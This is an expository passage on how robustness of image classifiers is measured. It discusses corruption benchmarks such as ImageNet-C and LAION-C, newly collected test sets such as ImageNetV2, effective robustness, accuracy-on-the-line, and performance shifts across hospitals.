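A and B have the same corruption error, 57% (200/350), and the same relative corruption error, 100% (150/150). But B gets every photograph wrong at severity 5. B is the better choice for someone whose photographs are only slightly damaged, and A is better for someone who expects severe damage. As with the noisy digits, the ranking depends on how severe the damage is, so a tester should publish the score for each severity.

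The choice of baseline can also affect how models rank. Suppose AlexNet gets 90% of noisy photographs wrong and 50% of brightened ones. Model X gets 45% and 50% wrong, and model Y gets 63% and 35% wrong. X has the lower plain average, 47.5% to 49%, but Y has the lower mCE, 70 to 75, because mCE divides each error rate by AlexNet's before averaging. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", which is true for putting corruptions on a common scale but not for ranking models. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and mCE.

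### Training on something similar

Developers can obey the rule and still prepare for the test. They often make classifiers more robust through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet-50 trained with speckle noise, which is not one of the 15 corruptions. Its mCE was 68.3, compared with 76.7 after ordinary training. Nearly three quarters of this improvement came from the three noise corruptions, and the score for zoom blur did not change.

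The similarity between training and test images can be less obvious. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on small photographs without motion blur. Some of the networks saw images made by overlaying shifted or rotated copies of a photograph. Overlaid shifted copies look much like a blur, and these networks did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images. Networks trained with altered colours showed no such improvement.

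To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained without special augmentation. They gave it photographs before and after an alteration $t$ and averaged the change in its last hidden layer:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right],$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the list of numbers in that layer for image $x$. Two alterations are similar if they change these numbers in a similar way. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption $c$ is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations:

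$$d = \min_{a}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\right\rVert.$$

They used the nearest sample instead of the average because a few relevant training examples are enough to reduce error. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

They then compared 512 augmentation methods. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so methods closer to a corruption usually had lower error on it. The measure worked poorly for brightness.

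PRIME, a later augmentation method, fits this pattern. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) left out added noise because most benchmarks forbid it, but mixing several random colour changes produced images that looked noisy. On 100 of the ImageNet categories, training with the colour changes alone raised accuracy under noise from 27.3% to 67.4%. Modas and colleagues see this as evidence that PRIME covers a wide range of distortions. It could also mean that PRIME happens to produce distortions similar to those in ImageNet-C, and testing on ImageNet-C cannot separate the two explanations.

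### Ten unfamiliar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second grid, ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the picture, and kept the 10 that were least similar to ImageNet-C by their measure. They set the severities so that both grids would be about equally hard for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, and fixed the selection method before looking at the results for other training methods. The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50, without the AlexNet adjustment.

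| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of simple changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 |
| AugMix (blends of simply altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted in artistic styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% | +3.4 |
| DeepAugment (copies distorted by an altered network) | 46.6% | 51.0% | +4.4 |
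| ANT (noise designed to be difficult) | 48.8% | 53.9% | +5.1 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian were each almost 9 points better than ordinary training on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix was still 5.3 points better, but Patch Gaussian was only 1.1 points better. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix lost as many points as Patch Gaussian, but it remained the best method because it had been 17 points better than ordinary training on ImageNet-C and was still 9 points better on the new corruptions.

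To check whether the new grid is harder for any good model, Mintun and colleagues tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on the new grid and two did slightly worse, which suggests that the losses in the table come from the mismatch between augmentations and corruptions.

These losses are probably larger than a developer should expect from a typical new corruption, because the researchers deliberately chose dissimilar ones. They also depend on a few corruptions, and without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be no better than ordinary training. For predicting how a model will handle an eleventh corruption, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to the number of images.

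### Corruptions that ImageNet-C repeats or leaves out

Fifteen corruptions may amount to fewer than fifteen separate tests if some are nearly the same. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this by training three copies of a network. One copy, $m_1$, trains partly on images with corruption 1, another, $m_2$, partly on images with corruption 2, and the third only on clean images. If $R_2^{m_1}$ is the accuracy of $m_1$ under corruption 2 divided by its accuracy on clean images, the overlapping score is

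$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{\text{clean}}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{\text{clean}}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{\text{clean}}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{\text{clean}}}\right)\right\}.$$

For example, suppose that in frost, a network trained on clean images keeps 40% of its accuracy, one trained on fog keeps 60%, and one trained on frost keeps 80%. Training on fog then gives half the benefit of training on frost itself, so the first fraction is 0.5. If training on frost gives a quarter of the benefit of training on fog when the networks are tested in fog, the second fraction is 0.25, and the score is the average of the two, 0.375. Two identical corruptions score 1.

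The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and so did many of the corruptions that damage fine texture. A model that handles one kind of noise therefore gets credit for it three times in the mCE. Laugros and colleagues put the noises, the blurs and pixelation in one group and the other seven corruptions in another, then compared four augmentation methods on each group.

They also looked for corruptions missing from ImageNet-C and found two that don't overlap with any of its 15. "Border" covers the edges of the picture with a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a square at a random position. The scores below are corruption errors, so lower is better.

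| Training method | Noises, blurs and pixelation | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods improved more on the first group. Three of them did worse than ordinary training on both new corruptions. One of these was DeepAugment, which did best on both ImageNet-C groups. A developer who chose a model by its mCE could therefore pick one that does worse when something blocks part of the view.

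Four models are a small sample, but Mintun and colleagues independently found the same pattern with their checkerboard corruption, which also hides parts of the picture. Stylized-ImageNet, ANT and DeepAugment again did worse on it than ordinary training, while AugMix did better.

### Real blurry photographs

A grid of simulated corruptions could still be useful if gains on it carry over to real photographs. Some researchers doubted that they do, so Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr in 100 of the ImageNet categories. They compared ResNet-50 error rates on these photographs with the average across ImageNet-C's four types of blur.

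| Training method | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Ten times as many labelled images | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real photographs, and training on images altered to fool the network hurt performance on both. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C can track performance on real corruptions.

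DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. If the two tests on real photographs are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 7-point gain is about 3 to 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. AugMix beat the larger training set by 5 points on simulated blur, but the two were practically equal on real blur. The gains may be smaller on real blur because the augmentations partly fit the simulated blurs. Some of the real photographs may also be too blurred for any model to classify, which would leave less room for improvement.

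This is good evidence that better scores on simulated blur predict better scores on real blur. It is weak evidence for the other 11 corruptions, because the study by Hendrycks and colleagues did not include collections of photographs with real fog, frost or sensor noise. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the simulated and real corruptions look alike. That would also explain why the augmentations in the Hendrycks study hardly helped with shopfronts in another country.

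### When nobody knows the training range

The rule against training on the corruptions assumes that developers know what is in their training data. That was reasonable for ImageNet, but many current models learn from hundreds of millions of web images. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a network pre-trained on about a billion Instagram pictures got 24.2% of artistic renditions wrong, compared with 57.5% for the same network trained without those pictures. Because Instagram contains many such renditions, the researchers could not tell whether the test was a distribution shift for that network.

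In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about ImageNet-C. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage. For a model trained on such data, a high ImageNet-C score may be closer to its accuracy under unchanged conditions than to its accuracy under a shift. However, a few examples do not show how common such images are or how much they improved the model's score.

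Li, Klein and colleagues then made LAION-C, a grid of six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines. LAION-C was about 70 from the web images and ImageNet-C about 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections. They also take models' lower scores on LAION-C as a sign that it is less familiar, but this is weaker evidence because they set its highest intensities to bring either people or a standard model down to chance accuracy.

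The best model in the published comparison averaged 67.5% accuracy in sorting the distorted pictures into 16 broad classes. The best of 19 human observers averaged 55.2%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 54.1% and a ResNet-50 19.9%. So some models perform well even on distortions they were probably not trained on, though they may be using the background when the object is mostly covered.

Among 40 models, the rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. If there were no ties, the two grids rank 83% of model pairs in the same order. ImageNet-C is therefore still useful for ranking models, although this comparison excluded models with less than 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C.

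The new grid is now public too, and the same researchers measured how much a developer could gain by training on it. They further trained a large model on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Someone who saw only the final scores could not tell this model from one that had learned to handle distortions in general.

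Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, took another approach and trained CLIP to forget DomainNet, a collection that includes clip art and sketches. Its accuracy on the clip art fell to 53.0%, compared with 67.0% for a version that had the same extra training without the forgetting. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 52.0% to 48.8%, so the forgetting damaged some general ability too, and the resulting model only approximates one that has never seen clip art.

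### ImageNet-C in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use ImageNet-C for new models. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large image network, reports the best result on it among the networks compared. The researchers tested the network by linear probing, with a classifier trained on clean ImageNet photographs. They chose the classifier's settings on ImageNet's validation images, the same photographs that ImageNet-C corrupts, so the test photographs were not strictly held out. This probably had only a small effect on the result, because they chose only a few settings.

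Two results labelled "ImageNet-C" may not be comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues got an mCE of 80.6 for a ResNet-50 that they trained with different code, about 4 points worse than the usual 76.7. For their 100-category test, Modas and colleagues divide by the errors of a standard model instead of AlexNet's. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapts ImageNet-C to test methods for removing a concept from a network's internal representation, rather than to rank classifiers by mCE.

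Other researchers have extended the idea to chatbots that accept images. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) applies fixed families of corruptions to many existing tests of these models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) adds geometric and resampling changes, and finds that the models are especially sensitive to them. ImageNet-C contains few such changes, so a good score on it would be weak evidence that a model can handle them.

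### Using a published grid

As in the bearing tests, a low score on a published grid is still strong evidence of a weakness. If a model fails on moderately defocused photographs, a buyer with a cheap camera has reason to worry, whatever the training data contained. A high score is useful to the same buyer if they expect defocus to be the problem. In both cases they need the defocus score at each severity, because the mCE averages defocus with snow, pixelation and many other corruptions.

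The grid also works for comparing training methods under controlled conditions, such as the same network trained only on ImageNet. Even then, a gain is more convincing if it appears in several corruptions that do not overlap. The 8-point gain from speckle noise, for instance, is mostly a gain in handling noise.

A claim that a classifier handles unknown corruptions needs a separate test. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing the corruptions into dissimilar sets, one for choosing a method and another for the final test. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions do not serve this purpose well because they resemble the main 15. When a model's training data is secret, a tester can invent a corruption after the model's release. The developers cannot have tuned the model to it, although the web images used in training may already contain something similar.

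## Newly collected photographs: separating robustness from accuracy

A tester can also collect new photographs instead of damaging old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated as closely as they could the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation set, which most developers use as their test set. They searched Flickr for pictures from about the same period and paid workers to pick out those that contained a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The workers also judged some of the original photographs, mixed in with the new ones. For each of the 1,000 categories, the researchers then chose ten new pictures with selection frequencies like those of the originals. These 10,000 photographs make up ImageNetV2.

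Every model tested was less accurate on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

### Why accuracy fell

Let $L_S$ be a model's error rate on the old test photographs and $L_{S'}$ its error rate on the new ones. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the error rates it would have on unlimited supplies of each kind. The increase in error then has three parts:

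$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{different photographs}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{tuning to the old test}}.$$

Chance can explain very little, because the 95% interval for a score on 10,000 photographs is at most about ±1 point.

Tuning was a more serious suspect. Developers had spent almost ten years choosing models by their scores on the same photographs. If this had inflated the scores, later models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old. But Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the two sets followed

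$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%,$$

so each point gained on the old photographs came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. The order of the models also stayed almost the same. This is good evidence against the worst kind of tuning, although tuning that inflated every model's score equally would leave the same pattern.

That leaves the photographs themselves. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same candidates, choosing pictures that more of the workers had picked:

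| Choice of photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy varies by almost 14 points across them. Changing a detail of how people selected the pictures turned a large loss in accuracy into a small gain.

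The matching may also have gone wrong. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) remeasured the selection frequencies and corrected for a statistical bias in the procedure. Such a bias can arise because a frequency based on about ten workers is noisy. If most candidates are hard to recognise, some of those picked by seven workers out of ten were picked that often by chance, and a larger group would pick them less often. After the correction, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from pictures that were harder than the researchers intended.

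### Effective and relative robustness

Because the models lie so close to a line, a model's accuracy on the old photographs is enough to predict its accuracy on the new ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used such predictions to separate robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve, $\beta$, to 78 standard models, which developers had trained on ImageNet without any special attempt at robustness. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that the curve predicts:

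$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\right).$$

In the invented example below, B is a larger network than A, and C is A retrained with altered images.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Loss | Predicted by the baseline | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 64% | 12 points | 63% | +1 point |
| B | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 74% | +1 point |
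| C | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 56% | +4 points |

B loses less accuracy than A because its ordinary accuracy is higher, so the smaller loss doesn't show that B is more robust. The baseline predicts a loss of 11 points for any standard model with B's ordinary accuracy and 13 for one with A's, and both models do 1 point better than predicted. That 1 point is weak evidence of robustness if the test has only 10,000 photographs, although testing all models on the same photographs cancels some of the chance variation.

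C has the highest effective robustness and the lowest shifted accuracy. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ with the model $f$ from which its developer started:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f).$$

For model C, this is 60 − 64 = −4 points. Retraining made the model less sensitive to the shift but worse at the task, and a user would be better off with model A. Taori and colleagues therefore want a method to improve both measures.

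They found a real case like C in a video test that counts a model as correct only if it is right on every one of several neighbouring frames. On one collection of videos, networks trained to resist adversarial changes (tiny alterations calculated to fool them) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

Effective robustness helps a researcher tell whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general. Someone choosing a classifier for the shifted condition can take the one with the highest shifted accuracy, which is B. Neither measure shows that a model keeps its accuracy, and all three models fail that test when the margin is 5 points.

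### From altered photographs to new ones

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 86 with some special protection, such as data augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. Most conditions were synthetic, made by altering existing photographs with noise, blur and so on, as in ImageNet-C. The natural ones used unaltered pictures, such as those in ImageNetV2, frames from videos, and photographs of household objects in unusual positions.

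Taori and colleagues tested whether models that resist synthetic damage better than their ordinary accuracy predicts also do better than predicted on new photographs, as they should if robustness were a general property. They compared effective robustness under the two kinds of shift, leaving out the standard models. The correlation between image corruptions and ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness, were better predictors than the average, but none was reliable across all the natural shifts.

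The correlations are also low because almost no model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict. They still count against using an average over corruptions as a general robustness score.

These results do not contradict the gains that Hendrycks and colleagues found on real blurry photographs, because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary, undamaged photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also compared error rates without adjusting for ordinary accuracy. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, some methods did carry over to one natural shift, artistic renditions of objects, where a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

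On most natural shifts, only training on more data helped, and it did not always help. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 categories of image had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. The most accurate model was trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google and had an effective robustness of 1.1, so it lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of 8.6. Another network trained on the same pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23.

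To test whether the number of pictures alone matters, Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet as small as one thirty-second of the full set. The networks became less accurate but stayed on the baseline. Removing categories had the same result. More pictures of the same kind therefore seem to improve accuracy without adding robustness, and the gains from the large collections may come from their variety. But the experiment covered only training sets smaller than ImageNet, so size could still have an effect in much larger ones.

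### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity in other data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy. Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A line fitted on this scale never predicts an impossible accuracy, whereas the line fitted to ImageNetV2 on ordinary axes predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 18% on the old photographs.

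For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line on the probit scale. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line explains.

| Shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same photographs with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
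| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, its training time, or the number of training images from the same source usually moved it along the line but not off it.

Recht and colleagues had already suggested how such a line could arise. Suppose every photograph has a difficulty $d$, every model has a skill $s$, and the model gets the photograph right with probability $\Phi(s-d)$. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy satisfies

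$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill on every test set, so plotting models' accuracy on one test set against their accuracy on another gives a straight line. Harder photographs move the line down, and a different spread of difficulty changes its slope. The derivation assumes that a single number describes each model's skill, so that the same photographs are hard for all models.

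Some shifts do not follow the pattern. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with an ordinary accuracy of 95% scored from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 photographs gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, which is consistent with the wide spread among models on very noisy digits.

Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to the structure of the noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, but the noise changed each pixel independently. When they used noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Their mathematical model had predicted this, but it covers only very simple data and doesn't explain why fog gives a line.

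### Two readings of the line

The encouraging interpretation is that ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. A developer who expects new photographs like those in ImageNetV2 can usually do well by picking the model with the best ordinary score. The line also suggests that shortcuts do little harm in practice. If better models owed their scores to features that fail on other data, they should do worse on that data.

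In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the line appears because the shortcuts still work in the test data. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark with the line is therefore misspecified, meaning that it does not test the weakness it is meant to test. Most of the leading datasets they examined had the line.

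Stanford HAI, which partly funded the work, uses collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A model can learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

This can produce a line, as in the following invented example. Suppose 1,000 X-rays from a new hospital show collapsed lungs, 800 of them from patients treated with a tube. One model ignores tubes and detects 70% of the cases in both groups, or 700 in all. Another relies on the tube and detects 95% of the treated cases but only 30% of the untreated ones, or 760 + 60 = 820 in all. If the training hospital has the same mix of patients, the second model detects 82% of cases at both hospitals and the first detects 70%, so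 the two models lie on a rising line. Yet the second model is worse for untreated patients, detecting 30% of their cases rather than 70%.

If a test that exposes shortcuts cannot show the line, then a test that shows the line does not expose shortcuts. But a test without the line may not expose them either. For example, Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 produces a weak correlation, which seems to come from the structure of the noise and not from a shortcut. A researcher who followed the advice to prefer benchmarks without the line would still have to find out why it is missing.

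Whether a test set is misspecified also depends on its purpose. If a user's future data will contain the same shortcuts in the same proportions, a test set with the line may predict the user's overall accuracy well. It becomes misleading when the proportions change or when errors in one group matter more than the average.

### Subsets in which better models do worse

Nobody usually knows which examples are the counterparts of the untreated patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a procedure, OODSelect, that searches for them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which models classified each shifted test example correctly. The procedure then looks for a subset $s$ with a fixed number of examples that minimises

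$$\operatorname{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}^{\,s}\right),$$

the correlation, across models, between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the subset. A negative value means that models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse there. To avoid fitting the quirks of particular models, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlation on models that had played no part in the search.

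The strongest result came from 1,800 models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested on a fifth collection. The correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). The table gives the size of the largest subset found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | All examples | Largest subset | Share |
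|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Everyday photographs from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A procedure that searches for a negative correlation might find one in any data, so it needs controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the subsets it found are not just collections of hard cases. On chest X-rays, the correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the search and the final test used different families of network. Choosing the images that looked least like the training data did not reproduce the negative correlations.

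These controls show that the result extends to new models, but the search and the final test use the same images. A hospital would need to recognise patients in these subsets in advance, and the subsets are hard to describe. Certain conditions of the lung lining were only slightly more common in one X-ray subset than in the full test set (68% against 61%). For everyday and wildlife photographs, language models gave inconsistent descriptions of the subsets.

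Wrong labels could also contribute. If a healthy lung is labeled "abnormal", a better model will more often classify it as normal, which counts as an error. Wrong labels can hardly explain 77% of the X-rays, but they might matter for a subset as small as 6% of the sketches.

A correlation of −0.60 also does not measure how much accuracy is lost, and the better models might lose 20 points on the subset or only 2. The finding is strong evidence that a rising line can hide a reversal, but weaker evidence about how much harm the reversal does.

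### How the baseline changes the answer

Effective robustness depends on which models define the baseline. In the invented example, B would have no effective robustness if the baseline predicted 75% for it instead of 74%. With the wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that models pre-trained on ImageNet follow a different line from those trained only on wildlife pictures, so a pre-trained model can look unusually robust against one baseline and ordinary against the other.

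The baseline can also be curved. ImageNet-A contains photographs that its makers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to the guessing rate of 0.5% on this set. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ordinary photographs came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line fitted to all the models would make many of them look robust or fragile only because of where they lie on the curve.

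The definition of effective robustness also assumes that the ordinary test resembles the model's training data, which isn't always true. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and used them to classify CIFAR-10 photographs without any training on CIFAR-10. The accuracies of these networks fell on a different line from those of models trained on CIFAR-10, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. This is probably because they lacked the advantage that training on CIFAR-10 gives on the old test set. Such a model can have higher effective robustness because it does worse on the ordinary test, even if it does no better on the shifted one. Relative robustness guards against this mistake if there is a suitable starting model for comparison.

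The hidden subsets also depend on the training data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested models trained on captioned images, without further training on any of the datasets, ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the selected subsets rose together, with correlations of at least 0.62. They warn against calling these models robust, because the training data may have included the test images or may have contained nothing similar to them.

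### Predicting shifted accuracy without labels

Labelling new data is expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy under new conditions from unlabelled inputs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Each method could use the model, labelled examples from the training conditions, and unlabelled examples from the new condition.

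One method, average thresholded confidence, uses the labelled examples to set a threshold on the model's confidence, then takes the share of new examples above it as the predicted accuracy. Another, agreement, measures how often different models give the same label to the new examples. A third, dispersion, measures how clearly the model's internal features separate the new examples into groups. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A value of 1 means the scores rank the models perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated to the true ranking, and −1 means they reverse it.

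| Shifted test data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Online comments | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.85 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.78 |

Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on the corrupted photographs, and none did on the wildlife photographs. The near-perfect results on ImageNetV2 are weak evidence for the methods, because ordinary accuracy already ranks those models almost perfectly. On the X-ray subgroup, where help would be most valuable, agreement tended to rank the better models lower. Dispersion did well there but ranked the models for online comments in almost reverse order, so a user without labels cannot reliably tell which method to trust.

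Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains the failures on subgroups. In one collection of portraits, most people with blond hair are women, so models use gender as a shortcut and confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence will then overestimate the models' accuracy on these men.

Even a perfect ranking of models would not show whether the best one is 90% or 60% accurate. A user can estimate its accuracy more dependably by labelling a modest random sample from the new condition. With 200 independent examples and an observed accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval is about ±5.5 points, which is narrow enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but too wide to confirm a small difference.

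## Hospitals: how far a few sites speak for the next one

A hospital choosing a classifier often has no labelled cases of its own to test it on, so it must rely on results from elsewhere. Those results are less useful the more accuracy varies from one hospital to the next.

*WILDS* (Koh et al., 2020) measured this variation on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. The researchers took ten slides from each hospital, on which pathologists had outlined the tumours, and cut the 50 slides into about 450,000 small patches. The classifier predicts whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Half the patches have tumour at the centre, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

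The researchers trained a network on slides from three hospitals, used a fourth to choose its settings, and tested it on a fifth. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting values.

| Test patches | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

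The first score probably overstates accuracy on new patients at the training hospitals, because the test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, a form of leakage. The second may also be a little high, because Koh and colleagues stopped each training run at the point where accuracy at the fourth hospital was best. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a rerun that avoided this by choosing the model on data from the training hospitals. The chosen model scored 96.6% at those hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. With only one run, small differences from the earlier results may be due to chance, but accuracy again fell at both new hospitals.

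To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were just harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so about 12 points of the loss came from having no training data from that hospital. The gain might have been larger with more than one slide.

### One held-out hospital, or ten training runs

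A tester who had only the fourth hospital would have expected about 85% accuracy at the next one, almost 15 points too high. The fourth hospital was also a poor guide to which training method would work best at the fifth. CORAL, which pushes a network to produce similar internal features for every hospital, scored slightly better than ordinary training at the fourth hospital (86.2%) but almost 11 points worse at the fifth (59.5%). Each method was run ten times, so the large gap at the fifth hospital probably isn't chance, though the small one at the fourth may be.

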